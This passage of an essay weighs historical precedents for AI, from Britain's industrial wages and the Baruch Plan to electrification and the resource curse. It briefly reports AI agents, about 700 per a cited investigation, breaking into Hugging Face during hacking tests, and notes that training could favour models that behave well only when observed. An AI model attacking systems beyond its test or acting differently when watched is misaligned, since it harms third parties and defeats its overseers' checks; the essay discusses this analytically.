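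Finally, a first adopter changes the conditions that other countries face. Between 1750 and 1880, Britain's share of world industrial production rose from 1.9 to 22.9 per cent, while India's fell from 24.5 to 2.7 per cent and China's from 32.8 to 12.5 per cent. Cheap British cloth ruined many Asian spinners and weavers. Treaties with China, Japan, the Ottoman Empire and others usually held tariffs on British goods to 5 per cent or less, so these countries could not protect their new factories. Britain had faced no such competitor when it industrialised.

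### Gerschenkron and Galton

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron turned these differences into a theory in a 1952 essay, *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*. A late industrialiser can borrow technology that the leader had to invent, so it has more to gain from a sudden effort. But it lacks things that Britain had built up slowly, such as private savings and experienced businessmen, and has to find substitutes. In Germany, large banks supplied the money and supervised the firms. In Russia, which was poorer still, the state took on this role and taxed the peasants to fund it. Gerschenkron therefore expected that the more backward a country was at the start, the faster its industry would grow, the larger its factories would be, and the more it would hold down ordinary people's consumption.

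If this is right, followers differ from Britain in a predictable direction, so averaging over them will not recover the British path. Crafts explains the contrast in finance similarly. Britain was rich, with low interest rates and plenty of private wealth, so its firms could sell shares and had less need of investment banks. But Geddes would recognise a weakness in Gerschenkron's theory, because he studied backward countries that did industrialise, while many others stayed poor despite having the same technology to borrow.

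Followers that copy the leader, or one another, also provide less evidence than independent cases would. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of some 350 peoples that counted which marriage customs occurred together. Francis Galton asked how many of the peoples had developed their customs independently. If twenty of them had taken a custom from one source, they were closer to one observation than to twenty. This became known as *Galton's problem*.

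A standard formula shows how much it can matter. If n cases have an average correlation of r with one another, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent cases:

effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten countries with a correlation of 0.5 between them provide as much evidence as 1.8 independent countries, and a hundred provide only as much as 2.0. Even with a correlation of 0.1, a hundred countries provide only as much evidence as about nine independent ones.

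Social insurance is a good example. Germany introduced compulsory sickness insurance for workers in 1883, and Austria followed in 1888. Britain, the first industrial country, did so in 1911, after its Chancellor of the Exchequer, David Lloyd George, had visited Germany to study its system. Someone who counts these as three cases of industrialisation leading to a welfare state is counting the German decision more than once. Researchers can judge how serious this problem is by looking for evidence of copying, such as official visits and borrowed legal wording. People who compare national AI laws will need to do the same.

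### Did British workers wait sixty years?

The most common precedent for AI's effect on jobs is the period when British workers seem to have gained little from industrialisation, which Allen (2009) named *Engels' pause*. Real wages, which are adjusted for the cost of living, grew by only 12 per cent from 1780 to 1840, while each worker's output grew by 46 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

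Allen argues that the new machines raised the demand for capital, which raised profits and held wages back. In his model, the owners saved and invested part of these profits, which funded growth. By the middle of the century, investment had caught up with what the technology required, so wages began to rise with output.

The wage figure comes from Charles Feinstein, and other historians have produced very different ones. Allen later kept Feinstein's earnings data but revised the price index. Gregory Clark built another price index, which gives much faster growth in real wages. Allen replies that some of Clark's changes made the index worse, and that combining the best parts of both gives a result much closer to Feinstein's. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, object that most series multiply a day's pay by an assumed 250 working days a year, although nobody knows how many days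 people worked. They instead collected 6,800 payments to men hired by the year, and added the value of their food and lodging.

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) gives the growth in each series from 1780 to 1840. Newer estimates put growth in output per worker at about 38 per cent, down from Allen's 46, and the last column uses the newer figure.

| Wage series | Growth in real wages, 1780–1840 | Points behind output per worker |
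|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% | 26 |
| Allen's revision of Feinstein | 18% | 20 |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | 3 |
| Clark | 46.5% | 8 ahead |

The pause therefore ranges from severe to non-existent, depending on the series. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a gain. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. Suppose a labourer's yearly income rose by 35 per cent while the working year grew from 250 to 300 days. Pay per day then rose by only 12.5 per cent, almost exactly Feinstein's figure, and most of the extra income came from working more days.

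Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher series, and keeps Allen's wages to test a separate claim, that the owners of machines took a growing share of national income from workers. The share that goes to labour is:

labour's share = real product wage ÷ output per worker

The *real product wage* is the money wage divided by the price of what the country produces. Allen had to use the price of what workers buy, because no good index of product prices existed. The two prices diverged in Britain because workers spent much of their pay on food, while the cotton goods that Britain exported were rapidly getting cheaper. From 1770 to 1840, output per worker rose by 43.9 per cent, the product wage by 39.8 per cent, and what wages could buy by 27.1 per cent. If labour began with 61 per cent of national income, its share in 1840 would be 61 × 1.398 ÷ 1.439, or about 59 per cent,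 using the product wage, and 54 per cent using the cost of living.

On these figures, workers' living standards fell behind output, but labour's share of national income hardly changed. Profits rose from 17 to 31 per cent of national income between 1770 and 1860, and the share going to landowners as rent fell by almost the same amount. Some of the benefit of cheaper cotton also went to customers abroad. Crafts concludes that economists who want an example of rapid labour-saving progress that badly hurt labour's share "must look elsewhere".

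Nobody disputes that some workers were ruined. The number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820 because mechanical spinning had made yarn cheap and plentiful. Power looms then replaced most of them, and only 43,000 were left by 1850. Their weekly money wages rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, then fell back to 75 in 1830.

Other things were also holding British wages down. Population grew by 1.13 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice the rate the earlier economy could have supported without a fall in wages. Crafts calculates that in earlier times the extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so even a small rise was a good result. The Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive, also held wages down. Allen suspects such events were incidental, because a model with only technology and investment reproduces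 the pattern quite well. We can't settle this from Britain alone, because it industrialised only once.

### Wages and politics in later industrialisers

If technology and investment were enough to cause a long pause in wage growth, later industrialisers should have had one too. Rapid industrialisation began in Germany in the 1840s, and Pfister's *Real Wages in Germany during the First Phase of Industrialization, 1850-1889* finds that the real wages of urban and industrial workers grew little before the 1880s. In Sweden, real wages began to rise in the mid-1850s, near the start of industrialisation, and outpaced output per person after 1880. Bengtsson's *Inequality and the working class in Scandinavia 1800 to 1910* finds that wages lagged behind output especially in Norway.

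| | Britain | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrialisation gathers speed | 1770s | 1840s | 1850s–1870s |
| Sustained growth in real wages | From about 1840 | From the 1880s | From the 1850s |
| Most men can vote in national elections | 1884 | 1871 | 1909 |
| First compulsory national insurance | 1911 | 1883 | 1913 |

The right to vote does not explain the differences. Swedish wages rose for half a century before most working men could vote, while German men could vote from 1871 and still waited for higher pay. The German vote gave workers less power than it appears to, because parliament could not dismiss the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck. He banned socialist organisations in 1878 and introduced sickness insurance five years later, partly to win workers away from them. In Britain, parties competed for the votes of skilled workers only after the worst of the pause in wage growth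 was over, and gave trade unions strong legal rights in 1875 and 1906.

Sweden is also a problem for Gerschenkron's theory, since he would have expected a country more backward than Germany to squeeze its workers harder. Emigration is one likely reason it did not. More than a million Swedes left between 1850 and 1930, mostly for the United States, which made labour scarcer and raised the wages of those who stayed. Railways and steamships, which the first industrialisers had developed, made this emigration possible, whereas British weavers in 1820 had no cheap passage to a booming industrial economy.

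Some lessons therefore hold only for Britain. One is how long workers waited for higher wages, since German workers waited perhaps forty years and Swedish workers hardly at all. Another is the slow growth of output, which came from having to invent and improve everything at home. Steam engines added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. A third is Britain's place in world trade, since few countries can ever supply 43 per cent of the world's manufactured exports, as Britain did in 1850. The German case does support the weaker claim that wages *can* lag for a generation during industrialisation, even in a country that can learn from another's example.

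Recent writing on AI tends to use the British case alone. Carl Benedikt Frey's 2019 book *The Technology Trap* treats Allen's figures of 46 and 12 per cent as a warning about automation. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites Allen on stagnant wages and Crafts on the slow effect of steam, and favours steering AI towards uses that create work for people, for instance in health and education. That may be good advice, but it needs evidence that governments can steer technology this way, and early industrial Britain provides little because it hardly tried. A forecast that AI will hold wages down for sixty years depends on choosing both Britain, the first adopter, and one of the two lower wage series.

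For many countries, India is the better precedent. Its weavers lost their customers to machines on another continent and had no new factories nearby to work in. Someone who wants to know what AI will do to call-centre workers in the Philippines should probably start with India.

### The first nuclear power

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. During that time it offered to give them up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study how that offer came about and what it implies for AI.

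The physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt about an arms race in 1944, before the bomb existed. In March 1946 a government committee, advised by a group under J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work. Bernard Baruch presented an altered version to the United Nations in June. Under his version, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would hand over its bombs only after the controls were in place. A few days later the Soviet Union proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons first. The talks had failed by the end of the year.

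Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons, which are easier to judge if we distinguish the kinds of claim they make. One is that proposals that normally seem naive can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough. This is a claim about possibility, and the Baruch Plan proves it. Other lessons are about mechanisms. Secrecy damaged deliberation, scientists shaped the proposals but could be dismissed by opponents as politically naive, and officials improvised with poor information instead of following a strategy. The documents can show that these things happened in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe also conclude that workable agreements are difficult to reach. This is a claim about frequency, and one failure is little evidence for it.

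They warn about this themselves, writing that the period is to some extent a single observation because one large shock could have changed the result. They suggest relying less on how the episode ended and more on the decisions made during it, such as how leaders responded to new information. This is sensible, but those decisions aren't independent, since the same few dozen people made most of them. Historians also know much less about the Soviet side, so it is hard to say which offer Stalin might have accepted.

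Zaidi and Dafoe also call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes, including mistrust, conflicting interests and incompatible expectations. If so, we can't tell which of them would be enough to prevent an agreement on AI if the others were absent. They list many differences between nuclear weapons and AI that would matter, including some that critics of the analogy raise, such as the role of private companies. More nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, but no such ceiling is visible for AI. Diplomats in 1946 had also seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, while people may have to negotiate over AI before anything comparable has happened.

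Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) is less cautious, though it admits uncertainty about which lessons matter most. It infers that international agreements are hard, especially with dictatorships, and that partial measures may be more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. The claim about dictatorships needs a comparison with talks between democracies, and the Soviet Union did sign a ban on most nuclear tests in 1963. The preference for partial measures has more support, because the IAEA and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came after the plan failed. But by then the Soviet Union had the bomb too. In a work that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the 1968 treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. That suggests the 1946 plan may have come too early, but it is little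 evidence of whether the plan's design was too ambitious.

### When to choose the first adopter

A first adopter is the right choice for questions about acting without precedent. If we want to know whether a country with a lead in AI might give it up for the sake of safety, the best case is the United States between 1945 and 1949, since no later nuclear power had a monopoly to give up. Early industrial Britain is a good case for studying how long a government takes to notice a kind of harm that nobody has seen before. Germany would be a misleading case because it industrialized later, when its officials could already read about the harms in Manchester.

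First adopters are a poor guide to what most countries will experience, because most will buy AI systems that others have developed, compete with firms that already use them, and copy existing laws. Their governments should study followers, preferably several that did not all copy the same neighbour. It also matters what a country was first at. In Ding's account of the second industrial revolution, the country that gained most had spread machine tools furthest but did not have the most advanced science.

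An author whose only case is a first adopter can still ask whether its unusual conditions could have affected the outcome, as high wages may have in Britain. If there is no plausible connection, the fact that the case came first is a weaker objection to using it.

### One transition or thousands?

The distinction between first and later adopters applies only partly to AI, because the world will go through the AI transition only once and no country has completed it. A government that adopts AI five years after the leaders can learn from their first five years, but it will have no example for the later stages.

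The number of cases depends on the *unit of analysis*, the kind of thing that counts as one case. Britain industrialised once, but it had thousands of parishes, and farmers in some of them bought threshing machines earlier than in others. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used these differences to study the "Captain Swing" riots of the early 1830s, and found more unrest where the machines had spread. Firms, cities and countries are likewise adopting AI at different dates, so we can compare how they change:

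estimated effect = change among early adopters − change among late adopters over the same period

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. But early adopters may have been growing faster anyway, which is the problem of unusual conditions again. Early adopters can also harm late adopters. Suppose that half of all firms adopt AI and increase their staff by 5 per cent, while the other half, which began with the same total staff, lose customers to them and cut their staff by 5 per cent. The formula gives an effect of plus 10 percentage points, although total employment has not changed. In 2020, Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo found that French manufacturing firms that bought robots hired more people, but their competitors cut so many jobs that employment fell overall.

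To detect this, a researcher has to compare whole industries or countries, which are fewer and copy one another more. Copying makes them less independent as evidence, which is known as Galton's problem. The problem may be especially severe with AI, because thousands of firms can depend on the same few models. If a thousand firms use one model safely for a year, their records are closer to one case than to a thousand, because they would all share any dangerous flaw in the model.

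Some outcomes, such as AI systems escaping human control everywhere, would leave no late adopters to compare. Studying firms can still show whether the early steps toward such an outcome occur, but not how often those steps would end in a global disaster. For example, a study could check whether managers stop reviewing an AI system's work once it has been reliable for a few months.

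## Carrying a finding from the past over to AI

A historical case, however carefully chosen, gives us a finding about the past. Applying that finding to AI takes an *argument by analogy*: two things are alike in some respects, one of them has a further feature, so the other probably has it too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in this way that other planets might have living creatures, because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. But he gave no reason to think that moons or rotation have much to do with life.

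The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains how later philosophers tried to improve on such arguments. In 1966 Mary Hesse distinguished similarities between two cases (*horizontal relations*), such as Earth and Mars both having moons, from connections within each case (*vertical relations*), such as liquid water sustaining life on Earth. She required the vertical relations to be causal, and rejected an analogy if researchers already knew that an essential part of the cause was missing from the new case.

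Counting the similarities between two cases doesn't show whether a finding carries over from one to the other, and an extra similarity can even weaken the argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, but it was more likely to support life then because cold makes life harder.

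Under Paul Bartha's 2010 theory, anyone who offers an analogy must state the *prior association*, the connection in the old case between the shared features and the result. They must also have reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case. The two cases can differ, as long as no difference breaks the connection, which would make it a *critical disanalogy*.

Most of the similarities Hatz found in works on the nuclear analogy, such as global danger and military use, are horizontal relations, and they do not explain why nuclear inspections work. Inspections work largely because making bomb fuel requires large plants and materials that inspectors can find and measure. If developers could train a dangerous AI system on ordinary computers scattered across many buildings, the analogy would fail for inspections, even if AI were as dangerous as the bomb.

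Hesse's causal requirement is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause that linked the twelve properties to the thirteenth, but the prediction was right. Franklin could also propose a test: "Let the experiment be made." People who predict how governments will handle superintelligence have no easy experiment to run, so they need better reasons in advance.

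### Korea and Vietnam

Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, studied how American officials used analogies before President Lyndon Johnson sent large ground forces to Vietnam in 1965. Khong argues that officials used them to work out what kind of conflict they faced, what was at stake and whether force would succeed, as well as to defend their decisions. Sceptics think leaders use analogies only to defend decisions they have already made.

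Khong's evidence is that officials compared Vietnam with Korea in private as well as in speeches, and that the comparison fits the details of their choice. In Korea, American troops had saved the south from a communist north, but China entered the war when they advanced towards its border. Johnson likewise sent troops to defend the south but did not invade the north. A comparison made only for show would not explain this restraint. The evidence is not conclusive, though, since officials had reason to worry about China in 1965 even without the memory of Korea.

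George Ball, the under secretary of state, had pointed out differences between the two wars in October 1964. The table lists some of them beside the similarities.

| | Korea, 1950 | Vietnam, 1964–65 | Does it affect whether troops could save the south? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division | Communist north, anti-communist south | The same | Not much |
| Neighbour of the north | China | China | Yes, it limits attacks on the north |
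| Form of attack | An army invaded across the border | Guerrilla war, with infiltration from the north | Yes |
| Government in the south | Stable | Repeated coups | Yes |
| International support | United Nations mandate | No such mandate | Somewhat |

The differences Ball pointed out were critical disanalogies in Bartha's sense. Troops who can stop an army at a border may not be able to stop guerrillas who live among the population, or keep a government in power when its own generals keep overthrowing it.

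Richard Neustadt and Ernest May of Harvard designed a routine for catching such errors in *Thinking in Time*, their 1986 book. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, describes its main steps:

1. List what is known about the situation, what is unclear, and what people merely presume.
2. When somebody offers an analogy, list the likenesses and differences. May advised more discussion if there were not at least three of each.
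3. Ask what new evidence would change a presumption.

The last step is "Alexander's question". Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked it before the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976.

The routine is easy to apply to the comparison between AI companies and tobacco companies. Tobacco companies are known to have concealed evidence of harm, but it is unclear what AI companies' unpublished tests show. People who draw the comparison presume that an AI company would hide a bad result if publishing it would hurt the company enough. An answer to Alexander's question might be a company that published such a result and delayed a profitable product because of it.

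Three likenesses and three differences can all be irrelevant, so the routine works best together with Bartha's requirement to state the connection. The routine also can't make anyone listen, as Ball discovered. Neustadt and May's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade him not to order the strike, and they dropped less useful comparisons with Suez and the Berlin blockade. Neustadt and May contrast this success with "horror stories" in which leaders used history badly, but Geddes would also want to know how often leaders examined their analogies carefully and failed anyway.

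### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Matthew Barnett, who criticised Kokotajlo's account of the conquistadors, has a broader objection to analogies about AI risk. People have compared AI to an alien species, an engineered virus and the sorcerer's apprentice. Barnett thinks such comparisons give the impression of a credible model of how AI will behave when no such model exists. One compares training an AI system to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming but could maul its owner as an adult. Barnett asks why the animal should be a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever.

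Barnett accepts the chimpanzee as an illustration that good early behaviour *might* not last, but not as evidence that it probably won't. Barnett also allows an author to use a comparison as one case in estimating a base rate, if the author searches for all the relevant cases and not only those with a suitable image.

The strongest of several online replies to Barnett is that Barnett has no detailed model either. Barnett expects AI systems to be socially integrated with people, because developers train them on human culture and customers want systems they can trust, and calls this a simple extension of existing trends. But choosing which trends to extend, and how far, also relies on comparisons, and these are harder to criticise because they are unstated. Others replied that an analogy is a quick way to find out where two people disagree. They suggested treating analogies as weak evidence,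 ranked below models and uncontroversial base rates, and offering a rival analogy alongside one's own.

Barnett is right about the chimpanzee, and stating the prior association shows why. Adult chimpanzees are dangerous because they inherit aggressive tendencies that a kind upbringing doesn't remove. Dogs are mostly safe because people bred them for tameness over thousands of years. Developers also select AI models for good behaviour, which supports the comparison with dogs. However, developers can select only for behaviour they observe, so they would also select a model that behaved well only when observed, which a puppy can't do. The remaining disagreement is about whether training removes bad tendencies or hides them, and researchers can study that directly in AI models without relying on either analogy.

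### When AI really is different

The opposite mistake is to reject every precedent because AI is different. People have learned to manage most dangerous technologies, but someone making this mistake will reply that superintelligence is unlike any of them. They will also say that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around any obstacle, such as slow clinical trials. Since nobody has specified this system, they can claim that it differs from any precedent in whatever way they need, and no evidence about existing AI can count against the claim.

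Some differences between AI and earlier technologies do limit what we can infer from the past. Electricity, television and telephones never automated all intellectual work, but this is very weak evidence about whether AI will, because none of them had a mechanism for doing it. In such cases we have to reason about the technology itself, even though that is unreliable.

A difference between AI and a past case is a legitimate reason to doubt that a finding carries over if the person citing it names the step in the mechanism that fails with AI, and applies the same difference to precedents that favour their own side. For example, someone who doubts Ding's forecast of a four-decade delay meets the first condition if their reason is that AI systems may do much of the adapting themselves, but not if it is only that AI is "unprecedented".

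Pessimists and optimists can both fail the second condition. A pessimist who dismisses past false alarms because no earlier technology could pursue its own goals must also dismiss tobacco and leaded petrol, at least as evidence about loss of control. An optimist who rejects the nuclear comparison because AI is software cannot then rely on electricity, which isn't software either, without explaining why the difference matters for controlling a technology but not for how fast people adopt it.

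Even a difference that meets both conditions only removes a precedent. It does not show that AI is dangerous.

### Electricity and the speed of AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for using an ordinary technology as the precedent for AI in a 2025 essay. They restated the case that September in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They expect AI, like electricity, to have profound effects, but gradually.

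Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took roughly two more decades to reach half. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building, which saved little. The big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory around the flow of work and changed how they trained workers.

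Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, divides the spread of AI into four stages. Developers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start using them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. The historical parallel is electricity, whose gains had to wait for people to reorganise their work. For the argument to carry over to AI, at least five conditions must hold.

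| Condition | Electricity | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects come from use, not development | Yes | Mostly, but not for some risks |
| Many people with access make little use of it | Yes | Less true than in 2024 |
| Unreliability limits use in important work | In the early years | Yes, but perhaps not for long |
| People have to do the adapting | Yes | Yes, though less so in software |
| The technology cannot remove the obstacles to its own use | Yes | Disputed |

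The condition about development failed in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack. No customer had to adopt the agents first. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a test with a route to the outside world is a kind of deployment, but slow adoption by customers would not protect against that kind.

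The evidence on use has changed quickly. Narayanan's slides report that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor reported that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users chose its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after the models' release. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users, but this includes people who ask one question a week. Spending is a better measure of serious use. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Customers who pay that much presumably use the models a great deal, although they may not yet be more productive.

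Reliability still favours the comparison with electricity. Prospect gives the failure of hospital tools for detecting sepsis as one reason to expect slow adoption. In February 2026 Narayanan, Kapoor and Stephan Rabanser proposed measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind, as the Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports. The gap can be large. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) finds that public models can complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, but only half the time. If the chance of failure is the same in each hour of a task, then:

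chance of success = 0.5^(hours ÷ 27)

AI could succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks up to about 23 minutes long. METR also finds that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If the length at 99 per cent success grew at the same rate, it would reach a full working day in about sixteen months. This rough calculation suggests that any delay from unreliability may not last decades.

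Some of the best evidence for slow effects comes from inside an AI company. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. This resembles a factory that installed electric motors but kept its old layout. However, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in November the lab's head said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Outside the industry, the journalist Thompson noted in May that employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate.

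The last condition is the most important one for people who expect AI to improve itself until it far exceeds human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many obstacles are outside the AI system, so a better design would not remove them. American air traffic control, for instance, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks. Kishtainy adds that much of the economy consists of physical work such as cutting hair, and that when the economist William Nordhaus tested for signs of runaway growth, he found most of the conditions far from met.

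This reply is stronger for benefits than for harms. A hospital needs approval, training and insurance before it can rely on a new system, but a criminal who uses AI to break into the hospital needs none of them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that a reader can accept one without the other. Their safety argument is that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right values, and that doing so isn't especially hard. Electrification doesn't support that argument, because electric motors never resisted their operators.

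Narayanan and Kapoor also say that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, nor a disappointing model more sympathetic to it, because they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep improving rapidly. This is consistent, but it makes Alexander's question more pressing. They give some answers. In a footnote, they acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. They are also turning their tests of AI agents into an early warning system, to show when agents become capable enough to transform particular kinds of work. If agents pass those thresholds and little changes, their theory will have passed a hard test.

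### Discounting a precedent

Someone who finds electrification a fair precedent may still doubt that AI belongs in the same class. A simple formula combines the two possibilities:

P(outcome) = s × p1 + (1 − s) × p2

Here s is the credence, or degree of belief, that AI belongs in the class. The outcome has probability p1 if AI belongs and p2 if it does not. Suppose the outcome is that AI eliminates a fifth of all office jobs within ten years. With invented values of s = 0.6, p1 = 0.1 and p2 = 0.5, its probability is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26.

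More than three-quarters of this figure comes from the second term, and electrification provides no information about p2. With s and p1 fixed, we know only that the figure is between 0.06 (if p2 is 0) and 0.46 (if p2 is 1). The next table keeps p1 at 0.1 and varies s and p2.

| | p2 = 0.1 | p2 = 0.5 | p2 = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| s = 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| s = 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

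All three inputs involve judgement. We can't calculate s as a frequency, because people dispute which class to use (the reference class problem again). Checking scope conditions gives reasons to raise or lower s, but no rule for how much to change it.

Slow effects so far are a weak reason to raise s, the probability that AI belongs in the class. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but objects that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. Suppose a slow start had a 90 per cent chance if AI belongs in the class and a 60 per cent chance if it does not. Observing a slow start should then raise s from 0.6 to 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.24), or about 0.69, which lowers the probability of the job losses only from 26 to 22 per cent.

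Even p1 is uncertain, because the class is small and its members differ. Steam took about sixty years from James Watt's patent of 1769 to have a large effect on British productivity. Electricity took about forty years from Edison's power station, and computers took about twenty-five from the first microprocessor in 1971. Kishtainy thinks AI's effects could arrive faster than those of earlier technologies. Giving more weight to computers than to steam leads to a higher p1 for the next ten years, though the intervals depend on where we start counting.

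Membership of the class is all or nothing in the formula, but AI may spread slowly through hospitals and quickly through software companies. If so, it would be better to estimate the expected job losses for each industry separately, each with its own s, and add them up.

To choose p2, we also have to say why AI might fall outside the class. If the reason is that AI systems do the adapting themselves, p2 should be high, because the main cause of delay would be gone. If the reason is that governments restrict AI far more tightly than they restricted electricity, p2 should be low.

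## A full argument worked through: oil wealth and AI wealth

Some governments already live off something other than their people's work, usually oil. In The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 series of online essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine treat such countries as a preview of those in which AI does most of the work. They think governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten or protect those in power. A government that lives off income tax gains much more from building schools than one that lives off oil, because educated people earn more and pay more tax. Drago and Laine expect that once AI can do nearly every job, governments will live off AI companies and their suppliers, and will stop investing in people who bring in nothing.

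The name comes from the *resource curse*, the idea that natural wealth tends to harm the countries that have it. Richard Auty, the geographer who first used the term in print, called it a "strong recurrent tendency" rather than an iron law, according to *The Resource Curse Revisited* (2015). A *rent* is roughly income above the cost of producing something, and a *rentier state* gets most of its revenue from rents.

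### The claim in testable form

The argument combines a causal claim about the past with a forecast about AI. A testable version of the causal claim is that governments that get most of their revenue from natural resources do less for ordinary people's health and schooling than similar governments without such revenue, because they don't need a productive population to tax. The proposed cause is the share of revenue that doesn't depend on people's work, and researchers can measure the outcome using child deaths and school enrolment. The forecast is that AI revenue will have the same effect, but stronger.

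The population is every state that has lived off resource revenue, and the background cases are similar states that have not. This population is small and recent. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) counts 49 countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person in 2006, but only four in 1949. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept much of the profit. One estimate it cites puts governments' share of the profit at 50 per cent in the early 1960s and 98 per cent by 1974, after a wave of nationalisations. Most oil states have therefore been rentier states for about fifty years.

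The next table sorts the main cases that Drago and Laine use. The percentages are theirs.

| Country | State revenue from resources | Type of case |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 75% | Extreme on the cause |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | About 33% | May not belong in the population |
| Norway | About 30% | Deviant |
| Oman | Not given | Most similar pair with Equatorial Guinea |
| Equatorial Guinea | Not given | Most similar pair with Oman |

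Drago and Laine define a rentier state as one that relies *predominantly* on rents. Of the three countries they give a figure for, only Saudi Arabia meets that definition.

Congo is their main example of failure. It has $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals, yet 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Divided among some 110 million people, the minerals would be worth about $220,000 each, not far below the $300,000 per person in Norway's oil fund. But Norway's fund comes from oil it has already sold, while Congo's untapped minerals provide no income for schools or rulers. The Congolese government raises very roughly $10 billion a year, or $90 a head. If a third of that comes from mining, it gets $30 a head from its resources. Countries are usually called oil-rich when their oil income or rents exceed $100 or $500 a head. Congo's total resource rents are small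 even if they are several times what the state collects.

The argument is stronger without Congo. Congo depends on mining for a large share of its revenue, but that share can mislead. *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Smith 2013) points out that when the rest of an economy fails for other reasons, resources make up more of what is left. Decades of war and misrule could explain both Congo's poverty and its dependence on mines. Congo also sells metals, and *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) finds that petroleum is the only resource that studies consistently link to less democracy and worse institutions.

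### Oil and democracy

Most research on the political effects of oil measures democracy, not health or schooling. This research is still relevant because one of a government's two reasons for looking after people is that they can remove it from power.

Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), challenged the belief that oil hinders democracy. They followed 53 countries that relied on resources, using data that go back as far as 1800, and checked whether each became less democratic as its resource income rose. Only eight seemed to, while 19 became more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern.

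Andersen and Ross replied that all 53 countries had the cause, so the study had no comparison group. This is the same mistake Geddes had objected to, except that the countries were chosen for sharing a cause rather than an outcome. The oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but the other countries became much more so. Andersen and Ross also thought that data from before the nationalisations hid the effect, because governments did not yet control the oil money. They used Haber and Menaldo's data to calculate how likely a country was to become a democracy in a given year.

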